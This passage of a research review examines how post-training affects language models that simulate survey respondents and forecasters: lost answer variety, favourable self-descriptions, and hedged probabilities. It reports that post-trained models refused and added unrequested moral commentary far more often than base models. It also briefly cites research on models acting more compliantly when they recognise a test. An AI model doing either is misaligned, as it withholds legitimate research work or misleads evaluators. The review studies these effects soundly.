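A sample can also be wrong because it lacks one kind of opinion. Lyman and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral AI. Each prompt gave a speaker an identity and an attitude toward a group, such as a Christian who dislikes atheists, and stopped just before the speaker's opinion of that group. The 450 combinations produced 5,400 replies across the 12 models, and GPT-4o coded them.

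The base models refused about 2 per cent of the time, and the post-trained models up to ten times as often. Given the same text, post-trained models added moral commentary to about 40 per cent of replies, compared with about 1 per cent for base models. An instruction not to editorialise or respond as an AI assistant helped, but almost a quarter of the replies still contained remarks in the assistant's voice.

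The researchers used that instruction when they compared content. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' replies were negative about the group, compared with only about 9 per cent of the post-trained models' replies. A simulated survey of prejudice would therefore find much less of it than the survey's designer had written into the personas. When the researchers asked the same personas about cargo shorts instead, the difference in negativity was no longer statistically significant. Because the error depends on the topic, it would distort a comparison between attitudes to minorities and attitudes to uncontroversial topics.

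Their second study repeated the four-word task from *Out of One, Many* with personas based on 1,322 human respondents. This time, post-training did not always make the results worse. The results below exclude one model that could not do the task in either version.

| Feature of the word lists | Effect of post-training |
|---|---|
| References to social groups | Fewer, and closer to the human rate |
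| Signs of the writer's own party | Closer to the human lists for every model except Llama 3 8B |
| Positive and negative tone | Corrected the base models' negativity, but went too far |
| Extreme descriptions | Fewer, and further from the human rate |
| Harsher words for Republicans than for Democrats | Gap much smaller than among people |

The post-trained models also followed the format better, whereas most base models kept writing after the fourth word. Refusals were very common in the first study but almost vanished here in both base and post-trained models, so a model's behaviour on one task may not predict its behaviour on a similar one.

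The last row of the table is compatible with the doubled group differences on the Pew questions because the two results compare different groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the groups answering the questions, whereas this row compares the groups being described. A post-trained model could exaggerate the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans on taxes and still describe both parties in equally polite terms.

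### Where the variety goes, country by country

Most of this evidence is American, but *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) used the World Values Survey to cover 12 countries on six continents. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and broad value orientation. The model then answered one of six questions as that person, for 10,000 answers in all.

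For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as the human answers, and 0.5 means they vary half as much. The table follows one model, Llama 3.1 70B, through the stages of its Tülu 3 post-training. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

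| Stage | Spread, all countries | Spread, Western | Spread, other | Exact answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After instruction tuning | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% |
| After preference optimisation | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% |

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to imitate good replies before any training on ranked ones, halved the spread and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The later stages changed little. Karouzos and colleagues also found that most of the loss came from imitation in one of the two Olmo routes they traced. The gap between Western and other countries first appeared during instruction tuning too. Ziaei suspects that the training data contain less about non-Western populations, but did not measure this.

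A low ratio is partly a consequence of the method. Ziaei ran the models at a temperature of zero, so a model always gave the same answer for two respondents with the same profile, although real people with the same profile often disagree. Ziaei calculates that even an ideal predictor that gave the average answer for each profile would have a ratio of only about 0.31. Some of the base model's extra spread is also not real disagreement, since its answers missed the respondent's own by 1.12 scale points on average, compared with 0.93 after instruction tuning. But the spread was not just noise, because the base model's overall distribution of answers was the closest to the human one of all the models tested.

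One of the six questions asks whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44. GPT-4o's answers to this question did not vary within any country. A Tülu model that Ziaei had trained further on survey answers gave "never" for all 1,544 respondents. "Never" is the answer one would want from an assistant, but a researcher studying attitudes to domestic violence would learn nothing from it.

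The further training on survey answers made that model the most accurate in the study, at 57.9 per cent, but cut its spread to 0.50 overall and 0.11 in Nigeria. Training on human data therefore does not restore variety by itself. This model was trained to rank each respondent's own answer above another respondent's, which pushes it towards the best single guess for each profile, whereas Centaur was trained to match the probabilities of human choices.

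Raising this model's temperature to 1.0 changed only 3.7 per cent of its answers and did not change their spread. Asking GPT-4o to answer as a randomly drawn member of the population, at a temperature of 1.0, helped only slightly, raising its ratio from 0.61 to 0.68. Ziaei had more success by switching from emulation to estimation, in which GPT-4o stated a distribution of answers for each profile and a computer drew one at random. On the question about wife-beating, this raised the ratio from 0 to 1.02. GPT-4o could therefore provide information about disagreement that was missing from its direct answers to that question.

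This repair has drawbacks. On the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, the stated distributions had twice the human spread. Over all six questions they were also too wide, at 1.34 times the human spread. Exact accuracy fell from 51 to 40 per cent, as expected when random draws replace best guesses. Estimating one question at a time also does not show how a person's answers are related. To find out whether people who distrust the government also distrust the churches, a researcher needs to simulate whole respondents, which means returning to emulation.

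### Questions on which people agree

Instruction tuning does less harm on questions where people mostly agree. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) combined 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests into one benchmark, *SimBench*. A score of 100 means the model reproduces the human distribution exactly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting an even split across the answer options. For 13 matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, they plotted the gain in score from instruction tuning against the entropy of the human answers, scaled so that 0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split.

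The gain was as large as 40 points on questions where people nearly agree. It fell steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.94) and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8, which corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24 per cent with two options, or something like 55, 25, 15 and 5 per cent with four. This evidence favours a post-trained model for questions with a clear majority view and a base model for questions that divide people almost evenly.

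But the comparison changes both the kind of model and the method of measuring its answers. Hu and colleagues took the base models' distributions from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked the instruction-tuned models to state percentages. In effect, they compared a form of emulation with estimation. They chose the method that suited each kind of model, and when they used letter probabilities for the tuned models too, the scores dropped sharply, often far below zero. A researcher who samples individual answers from a tuned model should therefore not expect the gains reported in the benchmark.

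The base models' advantage on divisive questions may also come simply from a tendency to split their answers evenly. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were close to an even split whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census.

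A model that always gave an even split would score very well on questions that divide people evenly and very badly on questions where they agree. SimBench shows this pattern, so its results could arise without any knowledge of public opinion. This explanation is less plausible for the Pew results, because the models there wrote free text without seeing answer letters, and the base models' group differences rose and fell with the human ones.

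Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the benefits of instruction tuning from its harm. In their regression, instruction tuning raised the score by 4.7 points overall. It added 6.5 points, which they attribute mostly to better instruction-following, and removed 1.7 points by lowering entropy. The 6.5-point gain must include some of the benefit of asking for percentages, so it probably overstates what the training itself contributed.

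### What lost variety does to an effect size

Researchers often report a difference between two groups as a standardised effect, which is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If a simulation gets the means right but its standard deviation is only 60 per cent of the human one, the effect is too large by a factor of 1 / 0.6 = 1.67. The 60 per cent figure is realistic, since in Ziaei's study GPT-4o kept 58 per cent of the human spread, Claude Opus 4 kept 60 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini kept 65 per cent.

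Suppose that two groups of people differ by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25, so the true standardized effect is 0.40. If a simulation reproduces the 10-point difference but has a standard deviation of 15, the effect comes out at 0.67. A researcher who used this simulation to plan a study with people would calculate that about 36 participants per group give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. With 36 per group the chance is actually about 40 per cent, and reaching 80 per cent would take about 100 per group.

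This assumes that the simulation gets the difference in means right. If it also doubled that difference, the effect would be too large by a factor of 3.3. The doubling on the Pew questions refers to whole distributions rather than means, so this figure is an illustration rather than an estimate. A base model would understate the effect. With 70 per cent of the true difference and 1.22 times the true spread, the effect would be a little over half its real size.

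Comparisons between countries would be distorted most, because the error differs by country. After instruction tuning, the Tülu model kept 81 per cent of the spread in human answers in the Western countries and 43 per cent in the others. The same true effect would appear 1.2 times its true size in the first group and 2.3 times in the second, so a researcher would conclude that the treatment works almost twice as well outside the West. Dividing by the right ratio would remove this error, but finding that ratio requires human answers to the same questions in each country. Statistical corrections that use a small human sample have the same requirement.

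## Answering personality and attitude questions: the pull towards favourable replies

A simulated sample can have the wrong average answer as well as the wrong spread. People answering questions about themselves tend to overstate what others admire and understate what others disapprove of, which psychologists call social desirability bias. One way to detect it is to count how often someone claims virtues that hardly anyone has all the time. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes an example from a 1960 scale by Crowne and Marlowe: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake".

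A language model could acquire a bias towards favourable answers from human text, since job applications and dating profiles are full of flattering self-descriptions. It could also acquire the bias from post-training, which rewards it for being helpful, patient and honest, qualities that many personality questionnaire items describe. The source matters because real survey answers already contain the human bias. A simulated respondent should be as biased as people are, and only bias beyond that level distorts a comparison with them.

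*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that pretraining and post-training both affect how models answer personality questions. Pretraining on different texts changed models' scores for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the effect.

### One question at a time, or twenty

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five personality questionnaire, answered on a scale from 1 to 5. They put 1 to 20 questions in each prompt and started a new session for every batch, so the model never saw its earlier answers. The table shows GPT-4's averages. The last column gives human averages taken from *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*. These are for a different Big Five questionnaire,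 so they are only a rough guide.

| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty per prompt | Shift in human standard deviations | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 | 3.04 |

Scores on every trait moved in the direction people admire. Increasing the number of questions from one to ten shifted the scores by 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Paraphrasing the questions, shuffling them or changing the temperature made little difference.

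Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models recognising the test. Given five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey shifted its answer to a single question about as much as showing it five questions together did.

O'Malley (2026) used a similar design in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, with four OpenAI models playing a random member of the public. The questionnaires covered anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly healthier when the model saw all the items together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, but its alcohol score rose from 2.5 to 5.2, which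 is less favourable.

However, answers to single questions are not necessarily unbiased. People in the general population average about 3 on the depression questionnaire, so GPT-4o mini's single-question score of 17.5 was much further from that average than its "biased" score of 5.6. In all 14 cases, the healthier score was closer to the published average for people. O'Malley did not test the models against these averages and warns that the averages come from particular populations, but the gaps are large. In the GPT-4 personality data, the answers to single questions are closer to people's for every trait except openness. A shift between two formats therefore shows that the format matters, but only human data can show which format gives the better estimate.

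### Favourable answers, agreement and avoidance of extremes

A high score on a favourable trait can have several causes. Suppose respondents rate two statements about themselves from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The second statement is reverse-keyed: agreement counts against the trait, so the researcher subtracts that answer from 6 before averaging the two.

| Pattern | "Is helpful and unselfish" | "Starts quarrels" | Agreeableness score |
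|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| More favourable self-description | 4.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Agreement with any statement | 4.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Avoidance of extremes | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

If agreeing with a statement is also the favourable answer, a researcher who uses only that statement can't distinguish a favourable self-description from a habit of agreeing, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Adding a reverse-keyed statement, for which the favourable answer is to disagree, separates the two. A model may also prefer high numbers or the last option, which can look like agreement. The researcher can check for this by swapping the labels so that 1 means "agree" and 5 means "disagree". If the model really agrees with the statement, its answer moves to the other end of the scale.

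Researchers can detect avoidance of extremes by comparing the spread of a model's answers with that of people's answers and checking where the model's answers cluster. A narrow spread alone is weak evidence, because post-training also makes replies more alike. Answers clustered around the midpoint of 3 suggest avoidance, but GPT-5's averages of 4.69 for both openness and conscientiousness, reported in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, do not. Avoidance can also be mistaken for a bad trait. When the models in O'Malley's study saw one anxiety question at a time, their answers averaged 1.9 to 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. These scores look like serious anxiety, but they may partly reflect a habit of choosing a middle option.

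Salecha and colleagues ran the reverse-keying check on GPT-4. The shift towards favourable scores was 1.15 standard deviations when they worded every item positively and 0.54 when they reversed every item. Agreement alone would have pushed the reversed version towards unfavourable scores, so it cannot fully explain the shift. If favourable self-description and agreement simply add up, favourable self-description contributes about 0.85, the average of the two figures, and agreement contributes about 0.3, half their difference. This rough split assumes that GPT-4 understood the negated items as well as the others.

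Comparisons between base models and their chat versions give little reason to attribute acquiescence to post-training. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested nine models, including three Llama 2 base models and their chat versions, on 2,578 pairs of survey questions. In some pairs, the second question had a change of wording or format known to shift people's answers, such as a leading phrase. In others, it had only typing errors or scrambled letters, which people read past. The models answered each version 50 times.

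No model reacted as people do across all five kinds of change. Chat training made the models less likely than their base versions to change their answers when the wording changed in ways that affect people, especially when it invited agreement. It also made them more sensitive to typing errors and scrambled letters, which do not affect people. Where both the base and chat model in a pair changed significantly, the chat model changed more in 21 of 27 comparisons.

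The agreement result is weak evidence, though. Tjuatja and colleagues invited agreement by starting questions with phrases such as "Wouldn't you agree". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the negative form itself influences people's answers, so these questions do not test agreement cleanly. It also notes that only 176 of the question pairs concerned agreement.

When a scale has no middle option, people tend to choose moderate answers over extreme ones. The same experiment suggests that the Llama 2 chat models have this tendency more strongly than the base models do.

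### What changes between a base model and its post-trained version

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that post-training makes models describe themselves more favourably. The paper compares four base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a 40-item questionnaire about values. In 11 of 12 comparisons, tuning raised scores for values that involve concern for others.

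They also measured the probability each model gave to ready-made replies to real users' requests. Human raters had linked these replies to the same values. On this measure, the scores rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. So the favourable shift appeared when a model described itself, but not consistently in the kinds of reply it would give to a user.

Part of the reason seems to be that tuned models recognise what a questionnaire is measuring. They could usually identify the value or trait behind a questionnaire item, but could hardly ever do so for the realistic replies. Song and colleagues therefore rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, an item about the importance of independence became a description of someone who fixes a leaking pipe with a video tutorial instead of calling a relative.

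On the original items, the value being measured explained 42 per cent of the variation in scores before tuning and 61 per cent after. On the rewritten items, it explained about 45 per cent both before and after. Tuning had a smaller effect on the rewritten items in all four pairs, but with so few pairs even a unanimous result gives only p = 0.06. Song and colleagues found no consistent effect of this kind on a Big Five questionnaire.

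*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar difference between groups of pretrained and instruction-tuned models. The tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their answers varied less on five of six traits.

Attitudes towards other people are a harder case. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) used factorial surveys, in which respondents judge short descriptions whose details vary at random. Because several details change at once, the survey's purpose is less obvious, and people answer more frankly. In one German survey, respondents played a landlord and rated how likely they were to invite an applicant to view a property. The table shows how the rating changed when the applicant was a trans woman instead of a man who is not trans. Among human respondents, the change was −0.21.

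| Pair | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.17 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.18 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.04 | 0.00 |

Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger favourable judgments learned in post-training. The largest Llama pair fits this explanation well, because its base model nearly matched the human prejudice and tuning reversed it. The other pairs fit poorly, because the Mistral base model already favoured trans women and tuning moved both Qwen models to zero rather than above it. Many of the base models' answers were unusable, which left less data for them. A preference for certain numbers is unlikely to explain the results, because Weeber and colleagues also ran the test with the scale labels reversed. They acknowledge that they have not proved the cause.

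Evidence from other tasks does not support a general shift towards positivity. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that preference optimisation made summaries more neutral, weakening their sentiment by 30 to 40 per cent with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and by 25 to 30 per cent with DPO. A researcher who measured tone from such a model's summaries would underestimate both how negative complaints were and how positive praise was. *OptimismBench* (2026) compared base and chat versions of eleven models and found that the direction of the shift depended on the model family. One small Qwen3 model was pessimistic before post-training and more pessimistic after it.

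### Rewording as a remedy

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested whether different wording brings a simulated population closer to a real one. They took ten questions on social and political topics from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey and simulated 5,441 respondents, as many as in the human data. Each had eight characteristics, such as race, age and party. They generated the answers with three post-trained models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini.

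The researchers compared the simulated answers with the human ones using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With the original wording, GPT-4.1-mini's divergence ranged from 0.003 on gun regulation to 0.25 on racial diversity, where it gave nearly the same answer for every simulated respondent. If all simulated respondents choose one option, a divergence of 0.25 means that only about 58 per cent of people chose it.

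The skew took a different form in each model. Llama 8B often gave only the most acceptable answer, for example on refugees and gay marriage. GPT-4.1-mini favoured acceptable or moderate answers. On several questions, Llama 70B chose both the most and the least acceptable answers too often and the middle ones too rarely, a pattern that social desirability alone cannot explain.

The next table gives GPT-4.1-mini's average gap at a temperature of zero. Lower is better.

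| Wording | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Original question | 0.103 |
| Neutral wording in the third person | 0.079 |
| Reversed question (possible for six questions only) | 0.242 |
| Instruction to value logic and evidence | 0.143 |
| Request for sincerity, with a promise not to judge | 0.148 |

With neutral wording, the model was asked what "this respondent" would think, without evaluative words. This reduced the gap on nine of ten questions for Llama 8B and six of ten for GPT-4.1-mini, but significantly reduced it on only two for Llama 70B. It also widened GPT-4.1-mini's gap on income inequality from 0.044 to 0.104. On all eight questions repeated in the 2024 survey, neutral wording moved GPT-4.1-mini's gap in the same direction as it had in 2020.

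Reversing the questions helped both Llama models on climate change, but all three models did worse on gender roles. The original question described a man who works while a woman looks after the home, and the reversed one described a couple who share both roles. Someone can approve of both arrangements, so the second question is not a true reversal of the first.

The request for sincerity, which is meant to put people at ease, often made the models' answers more uniform. Chapala and colleagues suspect that it made the models treat the question as an evaluation, citing earlier research in which models behaved more compliantly when they took a task for a test. That research, like the 2026 findings on models that recognise tests, concerns alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves safely, so it does not show how recognising a test affects survey answers.

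The divergence measures any difference from the human answers, so a smaller gap does not prove that social desirability bias fell. Raising GPT-4.1-mini's temperature to 1 reduced its average gap from 0.103 to 0.090 without any rewording. Chapala and colleagues also drew each simulated respondent's characteristics independently, so a liberal was as likely to be a Republican as a conservative was. This unrealistic population could shift the answers even if the model had no bias. Chapala and colleagues also acknowledge that a safe answer may reflect the model's ignorance of a group's opinions.

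Researchers can reduce favourable answers to personality questionnaires by changing the response format. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) had nine models answer as 50 invented people with known traits, first honestly and then to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, scores shifted significantly in the favourable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead chose which of two about equally desirable statements described the person better, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

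The paired format recovered the invented people's traits less accurately, although the correlation with the true profile mostly stayed at 0.5 or higher. Part of this loss may come from using 30 comparisons instead of 60 ratings. The models were also told to fake their answers, so the experiment does not show how much the format would reduce a bias that appears without such an instruction. The format suits self-descriptions better than policy questions, because a researcher who needs to know how many people support a policy cannot find out by asking them to choose between two equally respectable opinions.

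## Forecasting events and study results: hedged probabilities

Researchers can check a forecast against what happens, which makes hedging easier to detect here than in text coding, where it would appear as too many neutral labels. Attitude questions have no correct answers, so only human data can show that a model's replies are too favourable. Desai and colleagues found no forecasting in their audit of leading journals, so most of the evidence on forecasting comes from tournaments and from attempts to predict the results of experiments.

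*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative US samples. GPT-4 simulated the participants in each condition, and the researchers took the difference between conditions as the predicted treatment effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. A team that can afford to test only three of thirty messages could use such predictions to choose which three. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) applies the idea to field experiments, which are expensive and slow.

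Model forecasts can also stand in for expert expectations. Researchers sometimes ask experts to predict a study's results before they come out, to learn whether the results are surprising. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared two models with 119 experts on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between the combined forecasts and the actual effect sizes was 0.87 for the experts, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Other researchers use the forecast probability of a single event, such as a coup or a rise in interest rates, as a variable in a later analysis.

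High correlations can hide errors of scale, because doubling or halving every predicted effect leaves the correlation unchanged. The later version of the Hewitt study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that predictions systematically overestimated the 469 effects it covers. In a commentary, the economist Steve Bickley estimates that the predicted effects were around twice the real ones. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports an underestimate. GPT-4o mini predicted how often a typical user would click on different versions of a news headline, and its predictions recovered only 39 per cent of the real treatment effect.

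The studies' different methods may explain the contrast. Hewitt and colleagues had the model answer as individual people, whereas Spotify asked directly for an average. Answering as individuals exaggerated group differences in post-trained models on the Pew questions. But the models, outcomes and populations also differed, and neither study included a base model.

### Calibration and the Brier score

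A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, about 70 per cent of events forecast at 70 per cent should occur. To measure calibration error, researchers sort forecasts into bins, such as 60 to 70 per cent, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

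Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If 40 per cent of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 40 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one event from another. The Brier score also rewards telling them apart. For a forecast f and an outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score is

(f − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the true chance of the event is p and the forecaster reports f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for reporting something other than p. Statisticians call this score proper because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

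Suppose the true chance is 0.9. A forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A hedged forecast of 0.7, halfway between the true chance and 0.5, has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13. The table shows how much the same hedge raises the expected score at other probabilities.

| True chance | Hedged forecast | Expected score without hedging | Expected score with hedging |
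|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.240 | 0.243 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.188 | 0.203 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.130 |
| 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.020 | 0.077 |

Hedging barely worsens a forecast's score when the outcome is really uncertain, but worsens it a lot when the outcome is nearly settled. A model can therefore hedge heavily and still get a respectable average score on difficult questions.

### Early evidence from tournaments

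*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this hedging in a system that searched for news articles, had two versions of GPT-4 weigh the arguments and give probabilities, and combined the results. On 914 test questions from five forecasting platforms, the system had a Brier score of 0.179 (lower is better), against 0.149 for the human crowd and 0.208 for the best model working alone. On a separate set of validation questions, it beat the crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 0.3 and 0.7 (0.199 against 0.246) but did worse when the crowd was highly certain. It rarely gave low probabilities. Events that it rated very likely happened more often than it forecast, and events that it rated very unlikely happened less often.

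Halawi and colleagues hypothesise that the model's safety training caused the hedging. As evidence, they report that when the crowd's forecast was within 0.05 of 0 or 1, the system's accuracy was 7 per cent higher than the crowd's but its Brier score was 0.04 worse. The accuracy figure is puzzling, because a well-calibrated crowd this confident is right at least 95 per cent of the time, so a 7 per cent improvement should be impossible.

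The system's design could also explain the hedging. It averaged six forecasts after trimming the extremes, and averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle when they disagree. Three of the six came from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had fine-tuned on selected forecasts. To prepare that training data, the researchers dropped any forecast more than 0.15 away from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's. All 14 models they tested without the system were instruction-tuned, so they had no matched pair of models to separate the effect of safety training from these other causes.

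Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, found a different bias, towards "yes". They asked 12 models for the probability of 31 events in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The average forecast was 57 per cent, but only 14 of the events, or 45 per cent, happened. They suggest that this bias may be a form of acquiescence. With so few questions, the evidence is weak. If each event had independently had a 57 per cent chance, 14 or fewer would still have happened about 12 per cent of the time.

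Hedging and a lean towards "yes" both raise a model's forecast for an unlikely event. For a likely event, hedging lowers the forecast, while a lean towards "yes" still raises it. A researcher can separate the two by also asking for the probability that the event will not happen. If the two answers add up to more than 100 per cent, the model leans towards "yes", because hedging alone would leave the sum at 100.

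### Overconfident answers and cautious forecasts

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 provided early evidence that post-training harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves, whereas base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. However, these questions have known answers, and confidence here means the probability the model computes for an answer, not a number it writes down.

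The direction of the error also differs from the one Halawi and colleagues describe. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites earlier findings, including OpenAI's, that RLHF can "collapse" a model's output distribution onto a few answers, which tends to make it overconfident. In its own comparison, the Llama 2 base model was well calibrated for each wording of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

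*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) attributes the loss of calibration to one stage of post-training, DPO. It compares a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version that also went through DPO, measuring confidence as the share of a model's sampled answers that have the same meaning. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. According to the paper, this is because pretraining and instruction tuning both use the penalty −log p, a proper score like the Brier score, while DPO does not use a proper score. The comparison covers a single lineage of small models, but the explanation would apply to others.

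Reasoning training can also harm calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that a reward for correct answers alone gives a wrong answer the same score whether it was confident or cautious, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves.

None of this shows what happens when a researcher asks a post-trained model to state the probability of a future event. A model could be overconfident in the probabilities it computes for its answers and still write down timid forecasts. The evidence on stated forecasts is mixed:

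- *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models with prediction markets, whose prices the models could see. For events that later happened, most models gave lower probabilities than the market did, and they rarely came close to certainty even when the market did. This shows that the models were more cautious than the market. It does not show that they were miscalibrated, because the comparison left out the events that did not happen.
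- *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they rated likely. But when the prompt presented the task as a story, two Claude Sonnet models gave a probability of about 50 per cent to events that happened 80 per cent of the time.
- *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that stated probabilities often defaulted to conservative or generic values. Even so, reasoning-tuned models did better than what the paper calls their base counterparts, so that kind of post-training seems to have helped.

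A model can also hedge its probabilities without hedging its wording. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models used few softening words such as "possibly" and reported an average of 94 per cent confidence in their explanations across tasks. A researcher cannot infer from a model's assertive prose that its probabilities are extreme enough.

The early claim that safety training causes hedged forecasts is therefore still a hypothesis. The matched pairs show that preference training can damage calibration, mostly on factual questions. The tests on real events show cautious forecasts in some settings and overconfident ones in others, and most compare different models or prompts.

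### Training on outcomes, and forecasting performance now

Developers can reward good probabilities directly by computing the Brier score of a model's forecast after the event resolves and using the negative of that score as the reward. The model then does best by reporting the true chance. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a Qwen model this way on about 2,100 forecasting questions, letting it search for its own evidence. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of any frontier model in the comparison, and the share of questions on which it submitted a forecast rose from 79 per cent to almost 100. Its accuracy advantage was tiny, at 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the test had only 265 questions.

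The comparison shows that training on outcomes improved this model, but without the original base model it cannot show whether that training reversed damage from earlier post-training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that some set-ups for outcome training may encourage a model to fall back on base rates (how often events of a given kind usually happen). Such a model would look well calibrated, but its forecasts would vary too little between events, much like hedged ones.

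Forecasting performance has improved greatly since the 2024 studies. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of models with people, had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), against 0.081 for superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute has since published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Bots have also placed well in tournaments against people. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, but also ranked 33rd when compared with only the 54 who took part most fully.

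These results come from leading models and bots built for forecasting, and a researcher who sends a single prompt to a chat model may do much worse. Removing the news search and the specially trained model from Halawi and colleagues' system worsened its Brier score from 0.179 to 0.206, about the same as GPT-4 alone. Models that reach parity on average can also still hedge on nearly settled questions, where hedging does the most harm.

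Calibration can also differ widely between models. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) calculated the average squared gap between the forecasts and the share of events that happened for each of the 12 models in their study. It ranged from 0.027 for Falcon 180B to 0.212 for Cohere's Coral. These figures are rough because the study used only 31 questions, and comparing different models does not isolate the effect of post-training. But differences this large make it risky to assume that a correction for one model's confidence will suit another.

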